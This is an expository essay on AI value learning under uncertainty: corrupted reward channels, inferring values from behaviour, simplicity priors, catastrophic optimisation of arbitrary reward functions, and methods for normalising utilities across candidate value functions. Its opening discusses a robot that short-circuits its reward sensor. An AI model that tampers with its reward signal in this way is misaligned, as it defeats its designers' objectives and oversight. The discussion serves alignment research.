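The main theorem, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), is that if all reward functions and all faults in the reward signal are possible, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum. In the paper's example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot can learn nothing from its reward readings, because the reward for baking cakes might be false too.

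The proof uses the same pairing as the cancellation argument. Let $M$ be the highest total score any policy can get under R, and $m$ the lowest. A policy that gets $G$ under R has a regret of $M - G$. Under −R it gets $-G$, while the best available is $-m$, so its regret is $G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is half of that or more. If R is the function with the widest gap between best and worst, $M - m$ is the largest regret any policy could have under any function. Learning from the reward signal doesn't help. For each reward function and fault, Everitt and colleagues construct an opposite reward function and a matching fault that produce the same readings, so the robot behaves identically in both cases.

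In the example with X, Y and Z and scores between −1 and 1, the maximum regret is 2. Any fixed choice can lead to this regret, since some function gives that option −1 and another option 1. Choosing at random with equal chances lowers the worst case to 4/3, which occurs when one option scores 1 and the others −1. With two options, random choice lowers it to 1, half the maximum. So the lowest worst-case regret the system can achieve is at least half the maximum, and often more.

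Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to value learning. A system that has data on a person's behaviour but no information about how rational she is is in the same position as a robot whose reward sensor could have any fault. Whatever policy it follows, its regret is at least half the maximum under some value function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later measured regret as a share of the value attainable under each function, so that a function can't dominate because its scores are large. Given enough reward functions, every policy still loses at least half of the attainable value under some of them. For example, if one function rewards only the first of two states and another rewards only the second, an agent can do no better than alternate between the states.

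Everitt and colleagues do not find their theorem surprising, because if every fault is possible, the rewards the agent observes need not have any connection to the true ones. They then look for assumptions that restore the connection. Limiting the number of faulty states isn't enough by itself. They construct a case with at most two faulty states in which a Bayesian agent can still have a regret of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be faulty. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. This happens because the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation contradicts a faulty reading.

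If the agent can also learn about a state from elsewhere, such as from stories or a person's careful evaluation, it can compare sources. Suppose at most $q$ vantage points are faulty. The agent can work out the true reward function in finite expected time if it can view each state either from one point known to be sound or from more than $2q$ points, so that the sound points outnumber the faulty ones. If at most one point is faulty, three are enough. The proof doesn't use the agent's prior over reward functions. It does make an assumption about how errors are distributed, which is more realistic for sensors than for people. If someone makes the same mistake from every vantage point, adding more vantage points won't reveal it.

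### Favouring simple value functions

Scientists usually deal with an enormous set of hypotheses by favouring simple ones. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior based on program length, which in a simplified form halves a candidate's weight for each extra bit:

$$P(U) \propto 2^{-K(U)}$$

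A value function whose program is ten bits shorter than another's gets 1,024 times the weight. Unlike equal weights, these weights can add up to 1 even if there are infinitely many candidates. They also let the system generalise. "The kitchen is clean, whatever the day" takes a shorter program than a list of unrelated scores for each day, so evidence about Monday is also evidence about Tuesday. PreDCA, a proposal for identifying whose values to learn, also uses complexity.

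A simplicity prior breaks the tie between R and −R, but for a poor reason. The shortest program for −R is at most slightly longer than the one for R, since it only has to add a minus sign. If the sign adds one bit, R gets twice the weight of −R. A policy's expected value over the two is then 2/3 − 1/3, or one third, of its value under R, so the system ranks policies as R does. But a program that counts injuries is shorter than one that counts them and then reverses the sign, so before seeing any evidence, the system would assign a higher probability to injuries being good than to their being bad.

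Evidence can usually correct a prior that favours shorter programs. A candidate whose program is 1,000 bits longer than another's can become as probable after 1,000 independent observations that are each twice as likely under the longer candidate. But this requires observations that favour one candidate over the other, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour may never provide them for human values.

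### Planners and values

Armstrong and Mindermann make the generous assumption that the system is already given a person's full policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The system then tries to explain π as the result of a value function R and a *planner* p, which models how the person turns values into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if the planner, given R, produces exactly π.

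They first prove that any value function at all is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The policy therefore puts no restriction on R. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of the behaviour under R is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, the prior over planners. The one-in-ten error rate in the five-person example was a prior of this kind, with all its weight on a single planner.

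Armstrong and Mindermann show that the obvious remedy, a simplicity prior on the whole pair, does not exclude three degenerate pairs or the exact opposite of the correct pair. The table applies all four to a woman who searches her desk for her papers every morning.

| Pair | What the planner does | What she values | Her morning search, on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Produces π whatever the values are | Nothing; every score is 0 | She has no preferences and just searches |
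| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She searches because searching is what she wants |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | She hates searching and always does what she hates most |
| $(-p, -R)$ | Treats every value function as its opposite | The opposite of her real values | She wants her papers to stay lost and is bad at losing them |

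A system that believed the first account would have no reason to help her or to avoid harming her. If it believed the second, it would think her life was already perfect, since she always acts exactly as that account says she wants to. The third would give it a reason to prevent whatever she was about to do, and the fourth would give it a reason to hide the papers.

The degenerate pairs get a high weight because short programs can build them from the simplest compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its value function gives π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the first three pairs in the table. Each of them is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair, provided the programming language can express these steps briefly. The fourth pair only adds two minus signs to the simplest pair. By definition, −p given −R produces the same behaviour as p given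 R.

More observation would not help, because all these pairs predict the same action in every situation, so their relative weights never change. By contrast, when one experiment fails to distinguish two sets of preferences, a researcher can often tell them apart by watching the person in other environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win big, and takes his confident play as a sign that he does have them. In this hand the two value functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. Looking inside Alice's head to see whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's face could help tell them apart only if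 we already knew which parts of her brain represented cards and which represented Bob's confidence. Watching her in other games might settle the matter for a human observer, but that observer would already be assuming a great deal about how people think.

### Does a simplicity prior pick the wrong pair?

Complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some languages, such as one designed so that the program for the right pair is the single character "0". They restrict their theorems to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation are short, and they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A simplicity prior therefore depends on the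 choice of language, just as equal weights depend on the choice of partition. To write a language that gives the right answer the shortest program, a designer would already need to know that answer.

Even in a reasonable language, the theorems establish only that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair, the one that matches our judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, to be much more complex than the degenerate ones, which they conjecture. Their main argument is that a sensible pair contains a great deal of information about bias. For example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers can change what they will pay for goods, and a full account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way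 to infer values from behaviour without finding one.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. Human behaviour is complex too. If people act from wants and biases, the shortest program for their behaviour might be one that lists those wants and biases, and the degenerate pairs would be a few bits longer. Physics has degenerate pairs as well. A physicist explains events by laws and starting conditions, and few people would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics because she could instead pair an empty starting condition with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens.

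If the sensible pair is ten bits shorter than its degenerate rivals, a simplicity prior favours it by about 1,000 to 1. If it instead needs 100 extra bits to record which of a person's choices are mistakes, the prior favours each rival by about 10³⁰ to 1. The second case seems more likely, because a program can predict what someone will do without labelling any of her actions as mistakes, and a brain may contain nothing that divides neatly into a planner and a value function. Predicting every event would give a physicist most of what she wanted, but even perfect predictions of a person's actions would not show which of them a system should help with. The comparison with physics does show, however, that the conjecture is unproved and that a simplicity prior might work better than Armstrong and Mindermann expect.

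Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem. One could penalise programs for running slowly as well as for being long, but the pair with no preferences runs as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the other two can run nearly as fast if the planner can read the value function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner, or only the values, still allows at least one degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the values to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that used one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

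### Adding normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a designer has to add *normative assumptions*, their term for assumptions about values or planners that no observation could establish. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. They also note that people constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorems apply to people as well as machines, people must share some assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

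Two weak, plausible assumptions together exclude every pair in the table. The first is that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes the woman who always does what she hates most, the woman with no preferences, and, as long as the sensible planner beats chance, that planner's exact opposite. The second is that people care about what happens and not just about performing whatever actions they perform. This excludes the woman who searches for the sake of searching.

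Assuming that a person does better than chance and cares about outcomes doesn't settle the disagreements people actually have about what someone values. Suppose a man says he wants to quit smoking but keeps buying cigarettes. He may value his health and have a weak will, or he may value smoking and say he wants to quit to please his doctor. Both explanations fit the assumptions, but they imply opposite things about what a household robot should do with the cigarettes. To decide between them, the designer needs much more specific assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Supplying enough of these would mean describing a good part of the man's values by hand.

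It is also unclear whose assumptions the designer should use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite experiments in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a standard problem in decision theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Armstrong and Mindermann are right that something must be added to the data. But a designer who does not know whose values the system should serve also does not know whose idea of a mistake it should use, so the prior over planners raises the same question as the prior over values.

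### Optimising an arbitrary value function

A system that averages over every value function has no preferences, but one that picks a value function arbitrarily and pursues it is far more dangerous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse this second case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call a reward function *uninformed* if it carries no information about either the true reward function or the environment, such as a neural network with random parameters that scores camera images. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward that an agent with full knowledge of how its environment works can achieve by optimising an uninformed reward function.

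They compare this with the *contemporary value*, the highest expected true reward from a policy (a rule of behaviour) chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot that follows a random policy will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function will do everything it can to produce the images that happen to score highest, and the resulting world may look nothing like ours. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two values. In the cases they have in mind, the primordial value is close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1, and the contemporary value is well above it.

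This gap could not appear under a uniform prior that scored each policy's result independently, because the fallen robot and the rebuilt world would both have an expected value of zero. The gap depends on knowing that the present world is unusually good by human standards and that clumsy actions mostly leave it unchanged. Marklund and colleagues build this into their simplest model by assuming that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random attainable outcome.

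Their main theorem concerns how much a designer would have to tell the agent about the true reward function $r^*$ for the function it actually optimises, $\hat{r}$, to be safe:

$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^{\dagger}) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that $\hat{r}$ carries about $r^*$. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}$ is the greatest average chance that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome, $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\bar{V}$ and $\bar{\sigma}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward from optimising the best uninformed function. The last factor measures the distance between two probabilities and grows as the primordial value falls towards zero. The first factor is large because the designer cannot know which outcomes will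 be attainable, so she has to give the agent enough information to find a safe one in any environment.

The size of the requirement depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest model, each outcome scores 1 or 0. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the threshold is 0.5 and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in real cases. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

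The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, and argue that the requirement would still be very large if similar outcomes were about equally attainable. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. People generalise about one another's values all the time, so the independence assumption is the weakest point in the argument that the requirement is impossibly large. The requirement also applies only to a reward function fixed at the start. The agent could do better if it kept asking people questions, or if the designer limited how hard it optimised.

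Independence is also the main objection to using the uniform prior to describe people. Suppose that humans survive in one in a million of the outcomes a powerful system could bring about. If every outcome has an independent score from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be a person's favourite, so the probability that her favourite outcome has no humans in it is 999,999 in a million. The prior is meant to express ignorance, but it implies with great confidence that humans do not want to survive. Asking people about a thousand outcomes would correct the prior only for those thousand, because the scores are independent.

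A defender of maximum entropy can answer that it was only a starting point. Jaynes's method requires the designer to include whatever she can establish, and she can easily establish that most people want to live. But if the scores are independent, she would need a separate fact for every other kind of outcome. The prior becomes usable once she assumes that scores depend on a modest number of features that recur across outcomes, such as whether people are alive, healthy, safe and in company they like. One person's answer is then evidence about many outcomes. The designer has to choose those features herself, using what she already knows about people.

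## Why do equal probabilities not give candidates equal influence?

Even if the designer gives every candidate value function the same probability, one of them may dominate the decision. A value function's influence depends on both its probability and the size of the numbers it assigns to outcomes, and people's preferences don't determine how large those numbers should be.

### Utility has no natural unit

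Utility scales rest on a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It applies to anyone whose preferences among gambles are consistent in a few specified ways. For such a person, we can assign a number to each outcome so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The numbers are unique only up to a *positive affine transformation*, as *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives a machine-checked proof of the theorem, notes. If $U$ describes her preferences, then so does

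$$U'(o) = a\,U(o) + b, \qquad a > 0$$

In the five-person example, A gives X, Y and Z scores of 10, 6 and 0, so someone who holds A is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. Scores of 30, 18 and 0 would represent the same preferences, and so would 130, 118 and 100, so her choices among gambles could not show which set of numbers is right.

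*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) uses this freedom to put any utility function on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The five-person table similarly used a scale from 0 to 10, but a shared scale doesn't make the strengths of different people's preferences comparable. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) points out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

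The exponential formula for noisy choices doesn't measure how much people care, even though its predictions change when we multiply someone's scores. Under that formula, a person with scores of 30, 18 and 0 picks Y over X much less often than a person with scores of 10, 6 and 0. The difference reflects how reliably each person chooses, and a careless person may care just as much as a careful one.

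### Loudness

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, worked out how probability and scale combine. Let $s_U$ be the gap between the best and worst scores under a value function $U$, and let $n_U$ be the same function rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

$$U(o) = s_U\, n_U(o) + \min U$$

Substituting this into the expected value of an option $o$ gives two sums:

$$\sum_U P(U)\,U(o) = \sum_U P(U)\,s_U\,n_U(o) + \sum_U P(U)\min U$$

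The second sum is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the choice. Dividing the first sum by a positive number that is the same for every option doesn't affect the choice either. If that number is the total of all the products $P(V)\,s_V$, the weights in the first sum add up to 1:

$$L(U) = \frac{P(U)\,s_U}{\sum_V P(V)\,s_V}$$

Fallenstein and Stiennon call $L(U)$ the *loudness* of $U$. The system picks the option with the highest total of $L(U)\,n_U(o)$. If two designers disagree about both the probabilities and the scales, their systems will still behave identically as long as the products of probability and scale are in the same proportions.

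The table shows what happens when A, B and C each have a probability of 1/3 and the designer multiplies A's scores by 1, 2 or 3. The totals are on the original scale of 0 to 10.

| A multiplied by | Loudness of A, B, C | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3.33 | 5 | 6.67 | Z |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 | Y |
| 3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 6 | 5.4 | 4 | X |

The designer got these same three sets of weights earlier by counting value functions, camps and people. The system chooses Z until the multiplier reaches about 1.83, then Y until it reaches 2.25, and X after that. If two designers' systems choose differently, the designers may disagree about how many people hold A or about how much those people care.

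Loudness also changes with evidence as a probability would. Suppose again that the principal picks Y over X and that people make mistakes one time in ten. Starting from equal probabilities, the posteriors are 1/19 for A and 9/19 each for B and C. If A's scores are three times as large, the new loudnesses are 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, the same as the earlier posteriors from starting weights of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Loudness is still not a belief, because before any choice is observed, a company that shipped 1,000 robots should expect about 333 of them to have a principal who holds A, even though A's loudness is 3/5.

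Fallenstein and Stiennon argue that a designer might as well choose the loudnesses directly instead of setting a probability and a scale separately for each candidate. They say we clearly have intuitions about how likely a candidate is, but it is much less clear that we have any about how strong its preferences are. When a system is learning what some other agent wants, it uses a utility function only because one can describe that agent's behaviour. They see no sense in which the agent's preferences would be twice as strong under one hypothesis as under another. Their conclusion is true as far as the system's choices go, but a designer with a good survey of her customers has evidence for the probabilities and none for the scales. If she records only the product of the two, nobody can later tell which part of it to correct.

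She can't easily avoid the choice by combining the candidates in some other way. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) uses a version of Harsanyi's theorem to make this point. If a compromise has its own utility function, and always rates one option at least as highly as another when every party does, then that function must be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. The theorem does not specify the weights.

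### Putting candidates on a common scale

A *normalisation* is a rule for rescaling value functions so that they can be added together. Philosophers have studied such rules mainly for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares these rules and begins with two theories about population. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. Suppose someone could create either one person with a welfare of 10 or a thousand people with a welfare of 1 each. These options score 10 and 1 under the average theory, and 10 and 1,000 under the total theory. If she gives the total theory a probability of only 1%, the expected values are 10 and 10.99, so she creates the thousand people. With larger populations, an even smaller probability is enough.

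Four rules are the main contenders, and each makes a different quantity equal to 1 for every candidate:

- *Range* uses the gap between the best and worst options.
- *Mean-to-maximum* uses the gap between the best option and the average of all the options.
- *Variance* uses the variance of the scores across the options, which comes to the same thing as using the standard deviation.
- *Random dictator* uses the gap between the best option and what the candidate could expect if someone drew one candidate at random, according to their probabilities, and followed its first choice.

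*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets most such rules as measures of what someone would give up to control the decision. The range is what she would give up to take control from an opponent with exactly opposite preferences. Mean-to-maximum is what she would give up to replace a random choice, and the random dictator rule measures what she would give up to replace a lottery among the candidates. Variance depends on squared scores and doesn't fit this interpretation.

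Armstrong at first found mean-to-maximum the most appealing, because he saw an agent's job as moving the outcome from random to best. He saw less reason for the worst possible outcome to matter, and worried that counting it would invite extortion. But the range rule did best when he compared the rules' formal properties. The table also includes the random dictator rule, which he proposed later in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*.

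| Rule | Same scale for a value function and its opposite | Unaffected by duplicate options | Unaffected by irrelevant observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean-to-maximum | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Random dictator | No | Yes | Yes |

The running example shows why the first property matters. Each of B's scores is 10 minus A's. The average score is 5.33 under A and 4.67 under B, so the gap between average and maximum is 4.67 for A and 5.33 for B. Mean-to-maximum therefore gives A about 14% more influence than B, even though their preferences are exactly opposite.

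A less obvious problem with normalising by variance is that irrelevant observations can change a candidate's influence. Suppose a robot spends half its days filing papers and half cooking. One candidate cares only about the filing and another only about the cooking, and the stakes are equal. The designer calculates the variance over all the policies the robot could follow. She then notices that the papers come in red or blue ink, equally often, which matters to neither candidate. The robot could now follow one filing method for red papers and another for blue. Many of the new policies mix a good method with a bad one, so the first candidate gives them middling scores. The variance of its scores halves, and normalising then gives it √2 times its previous weight, an increase of about 41%. The best and worst policies are no better or worse than before, so the range is unaffected. Armstrong considers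 this a big worry, because a designer who uses variance can never safely leave irrelevant details out of her model.

All four rules also have two faults. Adding or removing an option can change how the system ranks the others, and people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their values.

### An option that nobody would pick

We can add an option W to the five-person example. People who hold A give it −90, and people who hold B or C give it 0. Everyone prefers Y to W, so there is no reason to choose W. But A's scores now run from −90 to 10, so range normalisation divides them by 100 instead of 10.

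| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected value, with weights 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 0.6 | 0.756 | 0.94 | 0 |

Before W appeared, the system chose X. Now it chooses Z, the original option that three of the five people like least. On the original scale, A's loudness has fallen from 60% to about 13%.

If all four options count equally, the mean-to-maximum and variance rules also switch to Z. They return to X if the designer splits each of X, Y and Z into 333 versions that differ only in the colour of a folder, because W is then one option in a thousand. The range rule still gives Z, because it ignores how common the extreme options are. Range is therefore sensitive to a single terrible option, and the other two rules to how the designer counts options, which is the partition problem again. Only the random dictator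 rule gives X throughout, because no candidate ranks W first.

Anyone who wants Z therefore has a reason to put W on the list, even if W could never happen. A commenter on Armstrong's *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* objects that nobody should be able to weaken a moral theory by adding impossible outcomes that it considers extremely good or bad. The commenter also sees a possible reply, which is that before we know which outcomes are possible, we might want a single compromise that covers all of them and doesn't change when some turn out to be impossible.

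An option nobody would choose can also be informative. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, describe a case with five kindergarten children. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If range normalisation looks only at these two options, the first wins by four votes to one, because an extra toy counts as much as a life. If we add options in which each of the other four children dies instead, the second option wins, because the added options show how little the extra toy matters, even though nobody would choose them.

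By the same reasoning, W shows that the people who hold A care much more about avoiding W than about getting X instead of Z. But the list includes an option that is dreadful for them and none that is comparably bad for the people who hold B or C. If the designer adds a fifth option, V, which A scores 0 and B and C score −90, every candidate has a range of 100. The expected values are then 0.96 for X, 0.954 for Y and 0.94 for Z, so the system goes back to X. The fairness of range normalisation therefore depends on which catastrophes are listed, and a designer who doesn't know whose values to serve is likely to list the ones she would fear herself.

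Peitler and Schlag prove that range is nevertheless the only rule that meets a set of attractive conditions, provided there are enough possible options. The planner's preferences must be consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, treat people alike, and favour any change that helps someone and hurts nobody. They must also ignore what people think of unavailable options. Finally, deleting a *comparable* option must not change the ranking of the rest. An option is comparable if, for each person, some gamble among the remaining options is exactly as good as the deleted one. W isn't comparable, since no gamble among X, Y and Z is as bad as −90 for someone who holds A, so the conditions allow the choice to change when W is deleted.

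Extending the last condition to every option would protect the system from W, but Peitler and Schlag show that no rule could then satisfy all the conditions. Someone who finds the switch to Z unacceptable has to give up one of the other conditions.

### Which decisions should set the scale?

A designer could normalise separately for each menu, or once over every option that might ever be on a menu. Peitler and Schlag's second theorem covers the latter case by relaxing the requirement to ignore options that are off the menu. The result is again range normalisation, with the range measured over all possible options.

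Normalising each menu separately can make a system's choices cyclical. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three theories. The first has a probability of 40% and ranks option R above Q and Q above P. The second has 30% and ranks P above R and R above Q, and the third has 30% and ranks Q above P and P above R. When only two options are available, every such rule gives each theory the same stake, so the system picks the option favoured by the theories with more total probability. It picks Q over P with 70% of the probability, R over Q with 70%, and P over R with 60%.

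Normalising each decision separately also hides differences in stakes, and a series of such decisions can leave everyone worse off. For example, there might be three equally likely candidates and three yes-or-no decisions. In each decision, a yes gives two candidates one point each and the third loses ten, with a different candidate losing each time. If the system gives every candidate an equal stake in each decision, it says yes all three times, and every candidate loses eight points overall. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation and several other methods that avoid comparing strengths directly can all recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite choices.

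Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set scales across all the decisions someone might face, weighting each by how likely she originally thought it was. They concede that this is much harder in practice. It also means that a designer who wants a prior over values first needs a prior over options.

A candidate's influence also depends on when the scales are set. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers someone who sets her scales while unsure how large the universe is. She will put almost all her effort into total utilitarianism if the universe proves larger than she expected, and almost none if it proves smaller. Armstrong tentatively suggested normalising separately for each possible size, but he saw problems with that and left the question open.

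### Measuring strength in dollars

A commenter on Armstrong's comparison suggested ignoring remote catastrophes and giving a dollar the same value under every candidate. Most decisions concern small changes, so it seems sensible to base the scale on them. The commenter admitted that this could give strange answers for a theory under which money doesn't matter, and proposed using a broad basket of resources instead. Armstrong objected that the value of a dollar reflects only small changes from the present situation, so two very similar value functions could get very different weights.

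Economists already use a dollar scale when they add up consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. In Peitler and Schlag's example, a company sells to equal numbers of students and adults. It could charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total in dollars | Total after range normalisation |
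|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and $35 | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 0.50 |
| $30 for everyone | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 0.39 |

The dollar scale favours the single price, while the range scale, which sets each group's surplus to 1 when the product is free, favours two prices. The single price could benefit everyone if the adults compensated the students, but that rarely happens. A dollar usually matters less to someone who has many of them, so giving it the same value for everyone gives rich people more influence. A dollar scale would be hard to defend for a household robot choosing among its owners' preferences, even though it would be easy to apply.

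### Does variance give every candidate an equal say?

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge these rules by the *principle of equal say*, which holds that theories with equal probability should, in some sense, have equal influence. Their main example against range normalisation is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and gives 1% to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie could save her family with a lie. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, while the absolutist theory classes almost every option as either permissible or forbidden. Range normalisation therefore makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under utilitarianism. Under this rule Sophie ought to tell the truth, even if the absolutist theory had a probability of only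 0.000001%.

Variance reduces the influence of a theory that puts nearly everything at one end of its scale or the other, because those scores are widely spread. The first argument for it is geometric. With *n* options, a value function is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A function that scores every option the same has no influence, so we can measure a candidate's say by its distance from the nearest such function. For A, the nearest one scores each option 5.33, and the distance is

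$$\sqrt{(10-5.33)^2 + (6-5.33)^2 + (0-5.33)^2} \approx 7.12$$

The distance is also 7.12 for B, and 7.07 for C. It is always proportional to the standard deviation, so equalizing the candidates' distances equalizes their variances. This result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports equalizing the range. If we add up the differences, it supports equalizing the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this argument does not settle the matter.

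Their second argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how probability is divided among the theories, and we give one theory slightly more. The chance that this switches the decision between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory's scale. Equalising this chance across theories means equalising the average gap between pairs of options. But a larger gap also means that a switch makes a larger difference in value on that scale. Multiplying the chance by the gap gives the squared gap, whose average over all pairs is twice the variance, so equal voting power in this sense requires equal variance.

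The second argument is better because it measures influence over decisions instead of distance in an abstract space. But it still assumes that the other theories are as likely to favour one option as another, which doesn't hold for a designer who knows that nearly everyone wants to survive.

Fairness also may not apply to theories at all. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that if a decision is unimportant according to a theory, we should represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. In the example, fairness clearly matters if the five people share the system. But if the weights are beliefs about which one of them is the principal, only that person can be treated unfairly, and what matters is how much she stands to lose.

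Equal variance doesn't guarantee that everyone who shares a system will want to take part. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes two agents who each choose between two actions. If each does what is best for itself, both get 0. Their utility functions have equal variance, so the rule just adds their scores and selects an outcome worth −1 to the first agent and 3 to the second. The first agent would do better by refusing to cooperate. This is one reason to use Nash's or Kalai and Smorodinsky's bargaining solutions, which choose a compromise directly.

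### Letting the candidates set each other's scales

The random dictator rule ignores W because it compares each candidate's best option only with what the other candidates would choose. It still allows compromise, because it uses the random dictator only to set the scales, and the system then adds up the scaled scores. Suppose several equally likely candidates each have a different favourite worth 1, and all value the same second choice at 1/2 and everything else at 0. With three or more candidates, the shared second choice wins, even though a random dictator would never pick it.

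The rule's drawback is that it counts agreement twice. With A, B and C at 1/3 each, a random dictator picks X one time in three and Z two times in three. Someone who holds A can then expect 3.33, which is 6.67 short of her best, while someone who holds B or C can expect 6.67, which is 3.33 short. The rule divides by these gaps, so it doubles the scale of B and C relative to A. Their combined share of the influence rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

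The designer can exploit this by adding another candidate almost identical to B, so the rule makes duplicate candidates more of a problem, although it solves the problem of duplicate options. Armstrong recognised this and considered a few repairs, but each made the system's values jump at some point as the probabilities changed.

### Turning uncertainty about values into uncertainty about consequences

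Armstrong (2017) tried to show in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* that symmetry can fix the scales in at least some cases. Candidate C scores X, Y and Z at 0, 5 and 10, and a new candidate D scores them at 10, 5 and 0. If the two are equally likely, they differ only in which option is called X and which is called Z, so it seems right to add their scores without rescaling. But this simple symmetry fails if D has a probability of 60% and C has 40%.

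Armstrong's solution is to redescribe the problem using a vending machine with three buttons and three prizes. The user knows that the prizes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to her. Button Y gives the middle prize, but she isn't sure how X and Z are wired. There is a 60% chance that X gives the best prize and Z the worst, and a 40% chance that they are the other way round. Her uncertainty is now entirely about consequences, and the expected values are 6 for X, 5 for Y and 4 for Z. Adding D and C with weights of 60% and 40% gives the same values. Armstrong therefore argues that the system should treat uncertainty between C and D as it would treat uncertainty about the wiring.

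The argument works whenever two value functions contain the same scores in a different order. Formally, there must be a permutation $\rho$ of the options such that

$$u(s) = v(\rho(s)) \quad \text{for every option } s$$

The system then acts as if it had one value function and was unsure which option led to which outcome. Armstrong's example has five options and two value functions that look quite different. After rescaling, both contain the scores −1, 0.5, 2, 3 and 3.5.

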